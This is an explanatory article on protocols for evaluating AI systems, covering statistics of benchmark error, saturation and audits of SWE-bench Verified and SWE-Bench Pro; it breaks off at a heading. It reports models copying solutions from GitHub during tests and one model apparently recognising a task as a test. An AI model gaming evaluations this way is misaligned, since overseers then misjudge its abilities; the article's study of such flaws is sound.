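# Fixed, procedurally generated, adaptive and interactive protocols for evaluating AI systems

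## What separates the four protocols

An evaluation protocol is the rule or person that decides which task an AI system gets next, together with the information used to make that decision. Some protocols resemble a written school exam, which gives every pupil the same questions. Others resemble an oral exam, in which the examiner hears each answer before thinking of the next question. There are also protocols in which a program makes up the questions or adjusts them to the answers so far.

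Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, split an evaluation into three functions, and the split makes it easy to see where the protocol sits:

result = AGGREGATE { SCORE(m, q) for every q in SELECT(Q) }

Q is a stock of items, each a test task with its scoring rule. SELECT returns the items to use, SCORE assigns a number to system m's response to each one, and AGGREGATE combines those numbers into a result. If SELECT returns the whole stock, SCORE is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and AGGREGATE takes the mean, the result is ordinary accuracy. Here, "protocol" means SELECT, but other writers use the word more broadly. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is a guide for outside evaluators from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of governments. It uses "evaluation protocol"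 for the whole operating procedure, including prompt format and scoring. *Eval Factsheets* (Bordes, Ross and colleagues, 2025), a scheme for documenting evaluations, does the same.

The harness is the software that presents the items, manages the system's memory and tools, and records the answers. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the evaluation harness, which runs the test, from the agent harness, which lets a model use tools and act over many steps. When someone evaluates "an agent", the system under test is the model together with its agent harness.

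### Four rules for the next item

*Paradigms of AI Evaluation* (Burden, Tešić and colleagues, 2025), a survey of more than 125 papers, divides protocols into these four types. To make its definitions exact, let xₜ be the item at step t, yₜ the system's response, and hₜ₋₁ = (x₁, y₁, …, xₜ₋₁, yₜ₋₁) the history before step t.

| Protocol | The next item | What the choice depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | xₜ = cₜ, a constant | nothing that happens during the test |
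| Procedurally generated | xₜ ~ D, a fresh draw from a stated distribution | chance |
| Adaptive | xₜ = f(hₜ₋₁), where f is a written rule | earlier items and responses |
| Interactive | xₜ = a person's choice after seeing hₜ₋₁ | earlier items and responses, and the person's judgement |

Under a fixed protocol every system gets the same items. Under a procedural one, two systems get different items from the same source, because D stays put whatever the systems answer. The last two rows look alike on paper, since both turn a history into a next item. But f exists before the test starts, and anyone can run it again on another system. Nobody can rerun a person's judgement in that way. (A person who followed a written rule to the letter would be running an adaptive test by hand.)

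The history in this notation is available to whoever or whatever chooses the items. The harness determines whether the system under test can also access it. An adaptive test can wipe the system's memory after every item, so that the system answers each one without access to the earlier ones. A person probing a chatbot usually carries on one conversation, so earlier exchanges can influence the chatbot's later answers as well as the person's later questions.

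### Arithmetic word problems under each protocol

Suppose an evaluator wants to know how well two systems, A and B, solve arithmetic word problems. A typical problem is "Maya has 14 stickers and buys 3 packs of 6. How many does she have now?" The answer, 32, takes two steps. SCORE is 1 if the final number is right and 0 otherwise. For simplicity, the problems in the fixed, procedural and adaptive tests contain only the numbers needed to solve them. A solves every such problem of up to four steps and fails every longer one, while B's limit is seven steps.

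For a fixed test, the evaluator writes 100 problems, ten at each length from one to ten steps, and gives all of them to both systems. A scores 40% and B scores 70%. If the evaluator runs the test again tomorrow, the scores will be the same.

For a procedural test, the evaluator writes a program instead. The program picks a length from one to ten at random, takes a template of that length and fills in the slots. In Maya's template, the starting number might run from 10 to 99, the packs from 2 to 9 and the pack size from 2 to 12, which gives 90 × 8 × 11 = 7,920 versions without changing the name. A's expected score is still 40%, but its score on 100 fresh problems now depends on the draw, with a standard error of √(0.4 × 0.6 / 100), or about 5 percentage points. A could easily score 36% in one run and 43% in the next with no change in the system.

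An adaptive test might start with a three-step problem, add a step after each right answer and remove one after each wrong answer. A's first ten problems then have 3, 4, 5, 4, 5, 4, 5, 4, 5 and 4 steps, and A gets six of them right. B's have 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 7, 8, 7 and 8 steps, and B gets seven right. Scores of 60 and 70 per cent badly understate the gap between the systems, and both scores get closer to 50 per cent as the test runs longer. The useful result is the level at which each system settles, which is between four and five steps for A and between seven and eight for B. Ten problems were enough to find these levels only because the imaginary systems have such sharp limits.

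In an interactive test, a person types the problems. She tries Maya's stickers, and A answers 32. She mentions that Maya's brother has 5 stickers of his own, and A answers 37. She removes the brother and gets 32 again, then adds a sister with 9 pencils and gets 41. After four problems, she can make a good guess at the fault, which is that A adds in any number it finds in the text. A score of two out of four wouldn't be meaningful, because she was looking for the mistake. The other three tests missed this fault because none of their problems contained an irrelevant number. But she doesn't know how often it would occur in ordinary use.

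All four tests used the same systems and scoring rule, and Maya's problem could have appeared in any of them. The tests differed in SELECT, and AGGREGATE had to change as a result. The mean was a sensible summary in two of the tests, nearly useless in another and meaningless in the remaining one.

### What a score is evidence of

Skill at arithmetic word problems is a construct, an ability or tendency that a test is meant to measure but that nobody can observe directly. Validity is the degree to which evidence supports the claim someone draws from a score. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing people's use of AI, gives the standard view that validity belongs to the interpretation of a score and never to the test itself. The claim that A can do school arithmetic needs much more defence than the claim that A solved 40 of these 100 problems.

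The same paper takes two threats to validity from the psychometrician Samuel Messick. A test can leave out part of the construct, as the word problems would if none required division. Its scores can also depend on something outside the construct, such as how well a system copes with convoluted English. A further problem is that one label can cover several constructs. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), which studies how agents are scored on a customer-service benchmark, divides "success" into whether the agent handled the task, whether it respected the policy and whether it made the right decision about committing to an action. A single scoring method may track some of these much better than others.

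Reliability is the degree to which repeating a measurement gives the same result. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a paper on using language models as judges, links random error to reliability and systematic error to validity. A's swing from 36% to 43% is random error. Using more problems would reduce it, but would not correct the score of a system that had learned the answers beforehand. Such a system can get the same undeserved score on every run, so a highly reliable test can still lead to a wrong conclusion.

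Contamination occurs when a system's training includes test items, their answers or close variants. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science says that training on a benchmark's format alone may also raise a score.

A test is saturated when systems score so near the maximum that it no longer separates them. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) call a benchmark saturated if its top systems are statistically indistinguishable and are close to the highest score that seems attainable. Five systems all scoring about 30% would meet only the first condition, which they call stagnation, and a better system might still score clearly higher. They found saturation in 29 of the 60 language-model benchmarks they examined.

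### Which traditions use which protocol

Burden and colleagues sorted their papers into six traditions, or "paradigms", and noted the protocol that characterised each one, where any did.

| Tradition | What its researchers mostly want | Characteristic protocol | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarking | to compare systems | fixed | 72 |
| Evals (safety testing) | assurance and understanding | interactive | 13 |
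| Construct-oriented | to measure underlying abilities | none | 15 |
| Exploratory | to test hypotheses about behaviour | none | 18 |
| Real-world impact | to compare effects in actual use | none | 4 |
| Test, evaluation, verification and validation | assurance, with guarantees where possible | none | 10 |

Benchmarking uses fixed protocols because, if every system faces the same test under the same conditions, differences in score should come from the systems. Safety testers use interactive protocols because they look for the worst that a system will do, and a person who can follow up a suspicious answer is well placed to find it. Surprisingly, neither procedural nor adaptive testing is characteristic of any tradition. One might expect construct-oriented papers to favor adaptive tests, since they borrow heavily from psychology, which has long used such tests.

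The counts show how many papers belong to each tradition, not what share of evaluations use each protocol. A few papers count twice, and Burden and colleagues warn that their selection may over-represent benchmarking.

### Two meanings of "interactive"

Burden and colleagues call an evaluation interactive when a human guides it in real time. In *Interactive Evaluation Requires a Design Science*, Xuan, Song and colleagues (2026) call a test interactive, with or without a human present, when the system acts on tools, an environment, users or other agents, when its earlier behaviour affects what it encounters next, and when that dependence matters for the judgement.

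A benchmark might require an agent to change the delivery address on an order in a web shop. Every agent starts with the same instruction and the same state of the shop, but each click determines which page the agent sees next, so one agent may end up in a menu that another never opens. Xuan and colleagues would call this interactive, but it is fixed under Burden and colleagues' definition, which depends only on the initial input and explicitly allows the run to unfold differently afterwards.

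Both classifications are right, because one describes how the evaluator picks the task and the other describes what happens during the task. *InteractiveWorld* (2026), a test environment for assistants that work from a user's first-person view, shows that what happens during the task matters too. It has 120 set tasks in a live environment. It also has a static version, made from the same scenes and recorded episodes, in which a model receives a fixed sequence of images. The static version inflated the scores of the eight models tested, and many tasks were solved in only one of the versions. Both versions have a fixed protocol and cover the same 120 tasks, so the choice of tasks cannot explain the difference.

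From here on, "interactive" is used in the first sense, meaning that a person chooses each next input live. Xuan and colleagues count environment suites such as ARC-AGI-3 as interactive evaluation, but being an environment suite is not enough to qualify under this definition.

Papers define "dynamic" evaluation differently. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination*, describe a general move from static to dynamic benchmarks as a response to contamination. Bordes and colleagues count procedural creation, adaptive generation and periodic refreshing of the data all as dynamic. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) defines an evaluation as a test distribution plus a scoring function, and calls it static whenever the distribution does not depend on the system under test. A program that generates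 new problems without regard to that system is therefore dynamic by Bordes and colleagues' definition but static by the 2026 paper's, so the four-way split avoids the word.

### Mixed cases

An adaptive test can draw its items from a file or from a program. Fluid Benchmarking, a method developed by Hofmann and colleagues, draws them from files of existing benchmarks, including the grade-school word problems of GSM8K. It estimates each item's difficulty from the results of 102 language models using item response theory, a family of statistical models that relate the chance of a right answer to ability and difficulty. It then gives each new system whichever remaining item would be most informative at the current estimate of the system's ability. Because the items themselves are fixed, the test keeps their weaknesses. A system that memorised GSM8K in training can still recall the answers, and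 the method cannot supply a problem harder than the hardest one in the file.

*From 0-Order Selection to 2-Order Judgment* (2026) uses that last limitation to argue for its own system, LogiHard, which generates logic problems at whatever difficulty the test needs next. In the notation above, xₜ ~ D(hₜ₋₁), so each item is a fresh draw from a distribution whose settings depend on the history. Burden and colleagues class both designs as adaptive, which seems right, because in both the next item depends on earlier answers. But the label does not indicate whether the items are new, so anyone worried about contamination has to check that separately.

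A dialogue of several turns can still be fixed. MT-Bench, a test of conversational ability, has 80 questions of two turns each, and the second turn is the same whatever the system replied to the first. Each question is effectively a single item in two parts, although a poor first reply stays in the conversation and may make the second reply worse. Xuan and colleagues also exclude scripted dialogues from their definition of "interactive".

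Protocols with simulated users are harder to classify. In τ-Bench, as Anthropic describes it, one language model plays a customer of a shop or an airline's booking service while the agent under test tries to help. The customer's replies depend on what the agent does, but the protocol is still fixed if the evaluator sets the customer's persona and goal beforehand. It would be adaptive if a program used the outcome of one case to choose the next.

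How to classify red-teaming, the deliberate attempt to provoke a system into bad behaviour, also depends on who chooses the prompts. Burden and colleagues call it interactive whether humans or automated agents carry it out, but only the human version fits their own definition. Red-teaming is adaptive when an automated attacker writes each prompt based on the system's earlier replies. An evaluator who saves the attacker's program and settings can run the same attacker against the next system.

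## Building and scoring a fixed test set

Under a fixed protocol, the evaluator settles everything about the items before testing any system. A wrong answer key or an ambiguous sentence then counts against every system tested, so most of the work comes before the first run.

The closest thing to an official manual is NIST AI 800-2, a draft that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released on January 30, 2026 and opened for comment until March 31. According to the accompanying notice, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft covers choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. No final version seems to have appeared by early December 2026, and the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science still cited the draft in its own guide in July. Both documents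 deal with selecting existing benchmarks, and the Network's guide expressly leaves out how to build one. Building a new test set takes extra work, mainly in writing and checking the items.

### Writing, checking and freezing the items

Evaluators start by stating the claim that the score is supposed to support. It needs to be specific enough that they know what to collect and what result would count against it, such as "B solves more of the word problems in current primary-school textbooks than A does" rather than "B is good at maths". The Network advises evaluators to define the construct in operational terms, state what it excludes and measure its components separately. It also recommends preregistration, in which the evaluators agree on the experiments and even a draft of the results report before they start work with the model.

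The evaluator next defines the population of tasks. For textbook problems, this means deciding which countries and school years to include, how many steps the problems take, and what share of them involve division or contain an irrelevant number. Three of the four arithmetic tests described earlier failed to reveal that System A added every number it found, because nobody had written such a list. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a paper on construct validity in language-model benchmarks, recommends using a representative dataset and measuring only the intended phenomenon.

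If the whole population already exists, as it does with textbook problems, the evaluator can draw a random sample from it. Otherwise people have to write items to fill quotas, such as 30 three-step problems that each include an irrelevant number. Several writers are better than one, because a system may do unusually well or badly on one person's style. The evaluator should also record which items belong together, such as five questions about the same passage, because this affects the error bars.

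Then someone who has not seen the answer key solves every item, and a third person settles any disagreement. This step is tedious and easy to skip, but errors in the key distort results. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes how researchers measured whether AI agents could tell which tasks they would fail. Some answers in the key of τ-Bench, a customer-service benchmark, were wrong, so an agent that was confident and right could look overconfident. When the researchers kept only tasks with verified answers, nearly every agent's score for predicting its own failures improved.

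A pilot on a few systems finds faults that careful reading misses. The scoring program might reject "32 stickers" because the answer key has only "32", or every system might misread the same sentence. The evaluator can also use the pilot to improve the prompt, as long as it doesn't use items from the final test. The Network suggests three separate sets: two to five items to look at by hand, 70–80% of the items for tuning, and 20–30% for the final result. At those proportions, a final test of 200 items requires about 670 to 1,000 items in total. The Network calls the percentages a rule of thumb, since the absolute number of tuning items is usually what matters.

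After the pilot, the evaluator freezes the set, gives it a version number and decides who may see the items. In the Network's recommended scheme, version 2.0.0 marks a significant change of design, 1.1.0 an addition or adjustment, and 1.0.1 a bug fix. If an error in the answer key turns up later, the evaluator can correct it and rescore every system's stored answers, so that no comparison mixes two versions. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a NIST testing programme, announced in July 2026, that keeps its datasets from developers to limit contamination.

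### Fixing the harness and running the test

The scoring rules should be the same for every system, but whether the prompts should be the same depends on the claim. An evaluator who wants to know how systems respond to one particular prompt has to hold it constant, while one who wants to know what each system can do at its best may need to tune the prompt for each system, preferably with the same effort. The evaluator also needs to record the rest of the configuration, including the model version, the provider, the reasoning effort, the tools and any safeguards. The provider matters because two providers can serve nominally the same model with different capabilities.

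The evaluator also chooses how many times a system attempts each item and how to combine the attempts, which can change the score substantially. Suppose a system has a 30% chance of solving an item on any one attempt, and it makes five independent attempts. Its expected mean score is 30%. Its chance of being right at least once, called pass@5, is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. Its chance of being right at least three times is only 16%. Pass@5 might suit a programmer who can check each attempt and discard the failures, but it would mislead someone who needs the first answer to be right.

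Before the full run, evaluators can do a small one to check that the harness works and that scores are close to published figures. If the scores are far off, the provider may be serving a degraded model. During the full run, the harness should save every input and output, because evaluators can't tell from an average score that a system found the answers online or refused half the questions.

The report should then give the number of items, the score with its standard error, and each system's result on each item. According to Princeton University's comment, AI 800-2 suggests considering both aggregate and item-level results. The item-level results are more valuable because anyone can use them to compare a later system with an earlier one question by question.

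### Comparing two systems question by question

The main strength of a fixed test set is that every system answers the same questions under the same conditions. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compares this to school exams. If one pupil scores 50% on this year's exam and another scored 60% on last year's, last year's exam may have been easier. The ten-point gap is better evidence of a difference in ability if both pupils took the same exam.

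Suppose A and B each answer the same 200 questions once. A gets 160 right (80%) and B gets 168 (84%).

| | B right | B wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A right | 154 | 6 | 160 |
| A wrong | 14 | 26 | 40 |
| Total | 168 | 32 | 200 |

Someone who knew only the two percentages would have to treat the scores as independent. The standard error of the difference would then be

√(0.80 × 0.20 / 200 + 0.84 × 0.16 / 200) ≈ 0.038, or 3.8 points.

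With the item-level results, the evaluator can subtract A's score from B's on every question. The difference is +1 on 14 questions, −1 on 6 and 0 on the other 180. Its mean is 8/200 = 0.04 and its variance is 20/200 − 0.04² = 0.0984, so the standard error is

√(0.0984 / 200) ≈ 0.022, or 2.2 points.

The estimate is still four points, but it is much more precise. Some questions are harder than others for both systems. This variation adds uncertainty to each system's score, but it cancels when the evaluator subtracts one system's score from the other's on each question. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) calls the improvement "free" because it needs no extra questions and appears whenever two systems tend to do badly on the same questions.

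The 95% interval for the difference, 1.96 standard errors either side, runs from −3.5 to 11.5 points without pairing and from −0.3 to 8.3 with pairing. Even the narrower interval just includes zero. A sign test, which uses only the 20 questions that separate the systems, gives weaker evidence of a difference. If neither system were better, each of those questions would be equally likely to favor either one, and a split at least as uneven as 14 to 6 would happen about 12% of the time.

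The evaluator can say that B answered more of these questions correctly in this run, and that this is some evidence that B is better at questions of this kind. She can't yet conclude that B is better or that the systems are equal, because the results fit an eight-point advantage for B as well as they fit no advantage.

How many questions would settle it? Miller gives a formula for planning a test. If V is the variance of the difference on one question and δ is the true difference that the evaluator wants to detect, then an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level requires

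n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V / δ²

questions. With V = 0.0984 and δ = 0.04, n is about 480. If each system got its own separate questions, V would be 0.2944, and each would need about 1,440. Miller's own example, with different assumptions, needs 969 questions to detect a three-point difference, and he suggests that new tests should have at least 1,000. Many well-known tests are far smaller.

All these calculations assume that the questions are independent. The reading test DROP has 9,622 questions but only 588 passages, and a system that misunderstands a passage may get several questions wrong at once. Miller allowed for this by computing the error from whole groups of questions. The standard error of a real model's score rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points on DROP, and from 0.86 to 1.62 points on MGSM, which has 250 maths problems, each in ten languages. Items that a generator makes from a shared template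 need the same correction.

### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues), which NIST published in February 2026 as NIST AI 800-3, distinguishes two quantities that a score of 84% can estimate. Benchmark accuracy is expected performance on exactly the items in the test, while generalized accuracy is expected performance on all the potential items similar to those.

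Most claims about a system's skill are claims about generalized accuracy, even when the person making them doesn't realize it, because hardly anyone cares about 200 particular word problems for their own sake. Occasionally people do want benchmark accuracy. Wang's examples are a driving theory test whose questions are public and a list of important open problems.

The two need different error bars. Let x be a system's chance of answering a given item correctly, which is near 1 for easy items and near 0 for hard ones. With n items and K attempts at each, the variances of the estimates are

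benchmark accuracy: mean of x(1 − x) / (nK)

generalized accuracy: variance of x / n + mean of x(1 − x) / (nK)

The term they share comes from randomness in the system's answers, since the system may get the same item right on one run and wrong on another. The extra term comes from the choice of items, since a different set of 200 would have been a little easier or harder. This matters only if the claim extends beyond the 200 items tested. Generalized accuracy therefore has the wider interval, unless every item is equally hard for the system.

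Miller works through an example where x is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the variance of x is 1/12 and the mean of x(1 − x) is 1/6. For a test of 200 items, these values give the following standard errors.

| Attempts per item | Benchmark accuracy | Generalized accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.9 points | 3.5 points |
| 2 | 2.0 | 2.9 |
| 4 | 1.4 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 2.2 |
| no limit | 0 | 2.0 |

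Repeated attempts can eliminate the error due to luck, but they provide no information about questions outside the set. The error for generalized accuracy stays above two points however many times the system attempts these 200 items. With a total of 2,000 answers, one attempt at each of 2,000 items gives an error of 1.1 points, compared with 2.2 for ten attempts at each of 200. New items take more work than new attempts because people have to write and check them.

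Treating ten attempts at each of 200 items as 2,000 independent answers would give an error of 1.1 points, half the true figure. Miller advises against lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its answers are, to reduce random variation, because the change may only move the variation somewhere else. In his true/false example, a system that was right 60% of the time on an item becomes right every time, and one that was right 40% of the time becomes wrong every time. This removes the randomness within each item but triples the variance between items, from 1/12 to 1/4.

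Repetition helps more when the evaluator also pairs the results. Pairing cancels much of the difference in difficulty between items, so luck accounts for a larger share of the remaining noise. Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that, after pairing, luck usually contributed more noise than the choice of questions. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the gap between two typical models must be about 11 points to be statistically significant when the results are unpaired and each model attempts each problem once. Pairing or averaging over many attempts alone lowers this to about 8 points, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4.

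The wider interval, for generalized accuracy, relies on Miller's assumption that the questions are a random draw from a "hypothetical, infinite, unseen" population. Most benchmarks instead consist of questions that people wrote and chose to keep, so the interval applies only to more questions produced in the same way. It doesn't cover topics the writers forgot, such as division in an arithmetic test.

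### Separating item difficulty from ability

Keller and colleagues recommend a method that is common in other fields but rare in AI evaluation, the generalized linear mixed model. In a simple version, pᵢⱼ is the chance that system i answers item j correctly, and

log( pᵢⱼ / (1 − pᵢⱼ) ) = aᵢ − dⱼ, where dⱼ ~ Normal(0, s²).

Here aᵢ is the system's ability and dⱼ is the item's difficulty. The left side is the logarithm of the odds, which can take any value, whereas a probability must stay between 0 and 1. The model is "mixed" because it has one fixed ability for each system but treats the item difficulties as random draws from a population with spread s.

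A fitting program looks for the abilities, difficulties and spread that make the whole table of right and wrong answers most probable. An item gets a high difficulty if even strong systems fail it, and a system gets a high ability if it solves items that other systems fail. This model has the same form as the simplest models in item response theory, which Fluid Benchmarking uses to choose its items.

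A system with an ability of 1.5 has an 82% chance of correctly answering an item of average difficulty (d = 0), 38% for a hard one (d = 2) and 97% for an easy one (d = −2). If the spread in difficulty is 2, its generalized accuracy, which is its average chance over the whole distribution of difficulties, is about 71%. The model can produce this figure because it includes an estimate of what other items would be like.

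*Beyond State-of-the-Art* (2026), a paper on the environmental impact of AI research, uses this method to compare several language models that answered yes/no questions about each of 200 research papers. The statistical model had a fixed effect for each language model and each question, and a random effect for each paper, since some papers are harder to read than others. For four of the language models, the test found no evidence of a difference from the reference model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. As with A and B, this does not show that the models are equally good.

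Keller and colleagues tried the approach on simulated data and on results from 22 frontier language models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (multilingual knowledge questions). According to NIST's summary of the GPQA-Diamond results, the methods gave similar accuracy figures but quite different intervals. The usual calculation, which divides the standard deviation by the square root of the number of questions, gave intervals that were too wide for benchmark accuracy because it includes the variation from choosing the questions. For generalized accuracy, it was valid but imprecise. Averaging several attempts per question narrowed the intervals, and the mixed model narrowed them further. Some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, so a leaderboard could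 rank them correctly on its own questions but give little reason to expect the same order on new ones.

The extra precision depends on further assumptions. The simple version above assumes that difficulties follow a bell curve and that an item that is hard for one system is hard for all. A system that had memorised a tenth of the answers would break the second assumption. NIST limits its claim for the method to statistical models that are "well specified", though the fitted model gives evaluators some ways to check whether the assumptions hold.

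On GPQA-Diamond, the difficulty estimates were particularly high for chemistry questions across the 22 models. The question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to these estimates, perhaps because different questions are hard for people and for language models, or perhaps because the labels were never accurate. In either case, an evaluator who wants a range of difficulty should select questions using pilot results rather than the writers' labels.

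The method can also separate inconsistency on a single question from differences between questions. A group of models averaged about 83% on two tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, one about reading small tables and the other about spotting invalid logical arguments. On the table task, the models were more consistent on each question, but their performance varied more from one question to the next. The logic task showed the opposite pattern. Princeton University researchers argue in their comment that this difference matters a good deal in practice, because developers can find and fix the cases in which an agent always fails, or keep the agent away from them, but can't do so if the agent fails on different tasks in every run.

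## How fixed test sets lose their meaning, and how to notice

The meaning of scores on a fixed test set can change even if the test doesn't, because the systems being tested change, and so does what their developers know about the test. Four causes account for most of this loss of meaning.

| Cause | Effect on scores | How it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Contamination | raises the scores of systems that met the items in training | a system recites items or answers, or does much better on old items than on comparable new ones |
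| Faulty items | lower the scores of systems that answer correctly | strong systems fail the same items, and reviewers find good answers among the failures |
| Saturation | squeezes the best systems together near the maximum | the gaps at the top are no bigger than the error bars |
| Repeated selection | favours whichever system was lucky on this set | the winner's lead shrinks on fresh items |

The causes often overlap. Faulty items, for instance, matter little until a test is nearly saturated. Suppose 10 of 200 items have a wrong answer key. A system that solves 40% of the sound items fails 114 of them, so the faulty items make up only 8% of its failures. A system that solves 98% of the sound items fails about four of them, so the faulty items make up most of its failures. It can improve much further only by giving wrong answers that match the key.

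### Flawed tests and remembered fixes in SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, had both faulty tasks and contamination. Each task gives the system a problem report from an open-source Python project and the code as it stood before the problem was fixed. The system writes its own fix, which must pass hidden tests taken from the original fix. OpenAI released the set in August 2024, after engineers reviewed 1,699 tasks from an older benchmark and removed those with unclear descriptions or unfair tests.

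By early 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks, 27.6% of the set, that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 (59.4%). In 49 of the flawed tasks, the tests required a detail of the original fix that the description did not specify. In 26, the tests checked for features that the description never mentioned, and the other seven had various faults.

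One flawed task is to make a diagramming tool read Python's type hints. Its tests import a function called `get_annotation`, but the task description doesn't include that name, so a correct fix fails if the function has any other name.

The 59.4% applies only to the audited tasks, which OpenAI chose because a strong model kept failing them. The 82 flawed tasks are 16.4% of the whole set. The audit did not cover the other 362 tasks, but o3 regularly solved them, so their tests accept at least some solutions. If no system could pass the 82 flawed tasks except by luck, the practical maximum score would be about 84%, and 80.9% would be close to it.

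A system can also pass a flawed task by remembering the original fix. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description doesn't ask for. The model's reasoning mentioned that Django, the web framework in question, might have added such a parameter around version 4.1. (It also mentioned hidden tests, so it apparently recognised the task as a test.)

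To look for contamination more widely, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about every task over 15 turns, changing its approach in response to their answers. All three reproduced the fix or exact details of some tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the changed code word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash recited details of a task's description and fix when given only the task's ID. GPT-5 had access to the answers, so for the worst cases of contamination a judge model checked that it hadn't revealed too much.

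This is convincing evidence that the models had seen some of the tasks in training, but it doesn't show how much this raised their scores. Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards*, looked for an effect on performance. They paired SWE-bench Verified tasks with bug fixes from the same projects that were not in the benchmark, and asked models which file needed changing. They dropped pairs in which either description gave the file away, which left 100. GPT-4.1 included a correct file in its three guesses for 71% of the benchmark tasks and 61% of the others. The 95% interval for that ten-point difference ran from −3 to 23 points, so the result was inconclusive, as it was for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The comparison fixes were also public, so the models may have seen both kinds in training, which would hide part of any effect.

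### The recommended successor

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, whose 731 public tasks require longer and more realistic changes. The best models' pass rate on these tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited this benchmark as well, and its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. AI agents supervised by humans judged 200 tasks to be broken, and a separate review by engineers, with five assigned to each task, found 249. According to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*, OpenAI retracted its recommendation on July 8, 2026, less than five months after making it.

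Other auditors also found many faults. VentureBeat reports that Datacurve, which makes a rival benchmark, found wrong verdicts in roughly a third of the SWE-Bench Pro trials it reviewed. Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, had two language models read each task's description and tests, and flagged the task if both models predicted that some reasonable fix would fail the tests. The method flagged 35% of SWE-Bench Pro and 23% of SWE-bench Verified. On tasks of known quality, it caught 89% of the overly strict ones and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones.

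The top 30 submissions to SWE-bench Verified solved 31% of the flagged tasks on average and 88% of the rest. Flagged tasks might be harder, so that gap alone doesn't prove that the tests were unfair. Aggarwal and Hu therefore had a model loosen the tests and regraded 2,186 failed solutions to flagged tasks. Of these, 61% passed. Counting them would add between 33 and 60 tasks to each submission's total, or up to 12 percentage points. Some of the gain probably comes from making the tests easier, because 29% of failed solutions also passed when the model had to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged.

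The most thorough repair came from a team that includes Scale AI, the company behind SWE-Bench Pro. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) repaired 391 tasks and discarded 89, together 66% of the original set. That figure counts changes rather than wrong verdicts, since for 223 of the repaired tasks they changed only the files that control grading. They accepted a rewritten description only after an engineer who had never seen the original task or its solution solved the new version from the text alone.

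Dan and colleagues also found that one model had copied solutions from GitHub, which hosts the projects, on 351 tasks that it passed. When the team blocked GitHub, the model passed only 237 of them. This kind of copying is easy to confuse with contamination. The Decoder reports that Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories. Yang and colleagues treat exposure in training, lookup during the test and leaks through the harness as separate routes that need separate evidence. Blocking network access prevents lookup, but a model can still reproduce solutions it memorized in training.

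### When the best systems have almost nothing left to fail

Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the 642 tasks in the repaired set. Much of the apparent room for improvement had come from faults in the benchmark. One group of 27 tasks with repaired descriptions included 18 that every earlier system had failed. After the repair, all the frontier systems solved 15 of those 18.

The two best systems failed four and six tasks, a difference too small to be meaningful. But Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 87.2%, so the set can still help someone choose among cheaper models. It can also reveal a fault in a new version of a product, since a failure on a task that every recent system solves is worth investigating. Dan and colleagues selected 51 hard tasks on which scores range from 52.9% to 98.0%. They chose those tasks partly because models had failed them, which probably makes those models' scores a little low.

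Akhtar and colleagues offer a formula for the degree of saturation. If s₁ and s₅ are the best and fifth-best scores and SE is the standard error of their difference, then

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE and saturation index = exp(−R²).

The index is near 1 when the five scores are indistinguishable and near 0 when they are far apart. Akhtar and colleagues calculate SE with the square root of the number of items instead of the number itself, so that very large benchmarks don't dominate. On the repaired SWE-Bench Pro, the best score is 99.4% and the fifth is 95.6%. Their method gives an SE of 4.4 points and an index of 0.47, which they would call moderate saturation. With the actual number of items, 642, SE falls to 0.9 points and the index is practically zero.

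In their own check, switching to the actual number of items hardly changed the ranking of the 60 benchmarks, but only 18% of them stayed in the same saturation band, out of five. The index is therefore better for comparing benchmarks than for deciding whether one is saturated.

Saturation can also prompt researchers to ask how far an ability extends. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) studied CORE-Bench, in which agents reproduce published results using the papers' code and data. After scores saturated, they corrected flaws in the original tasks and added 19 new ones, covering physics, engineering and economics as well as computer science.

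### ARC-AGI-3, from under 1% to 100%

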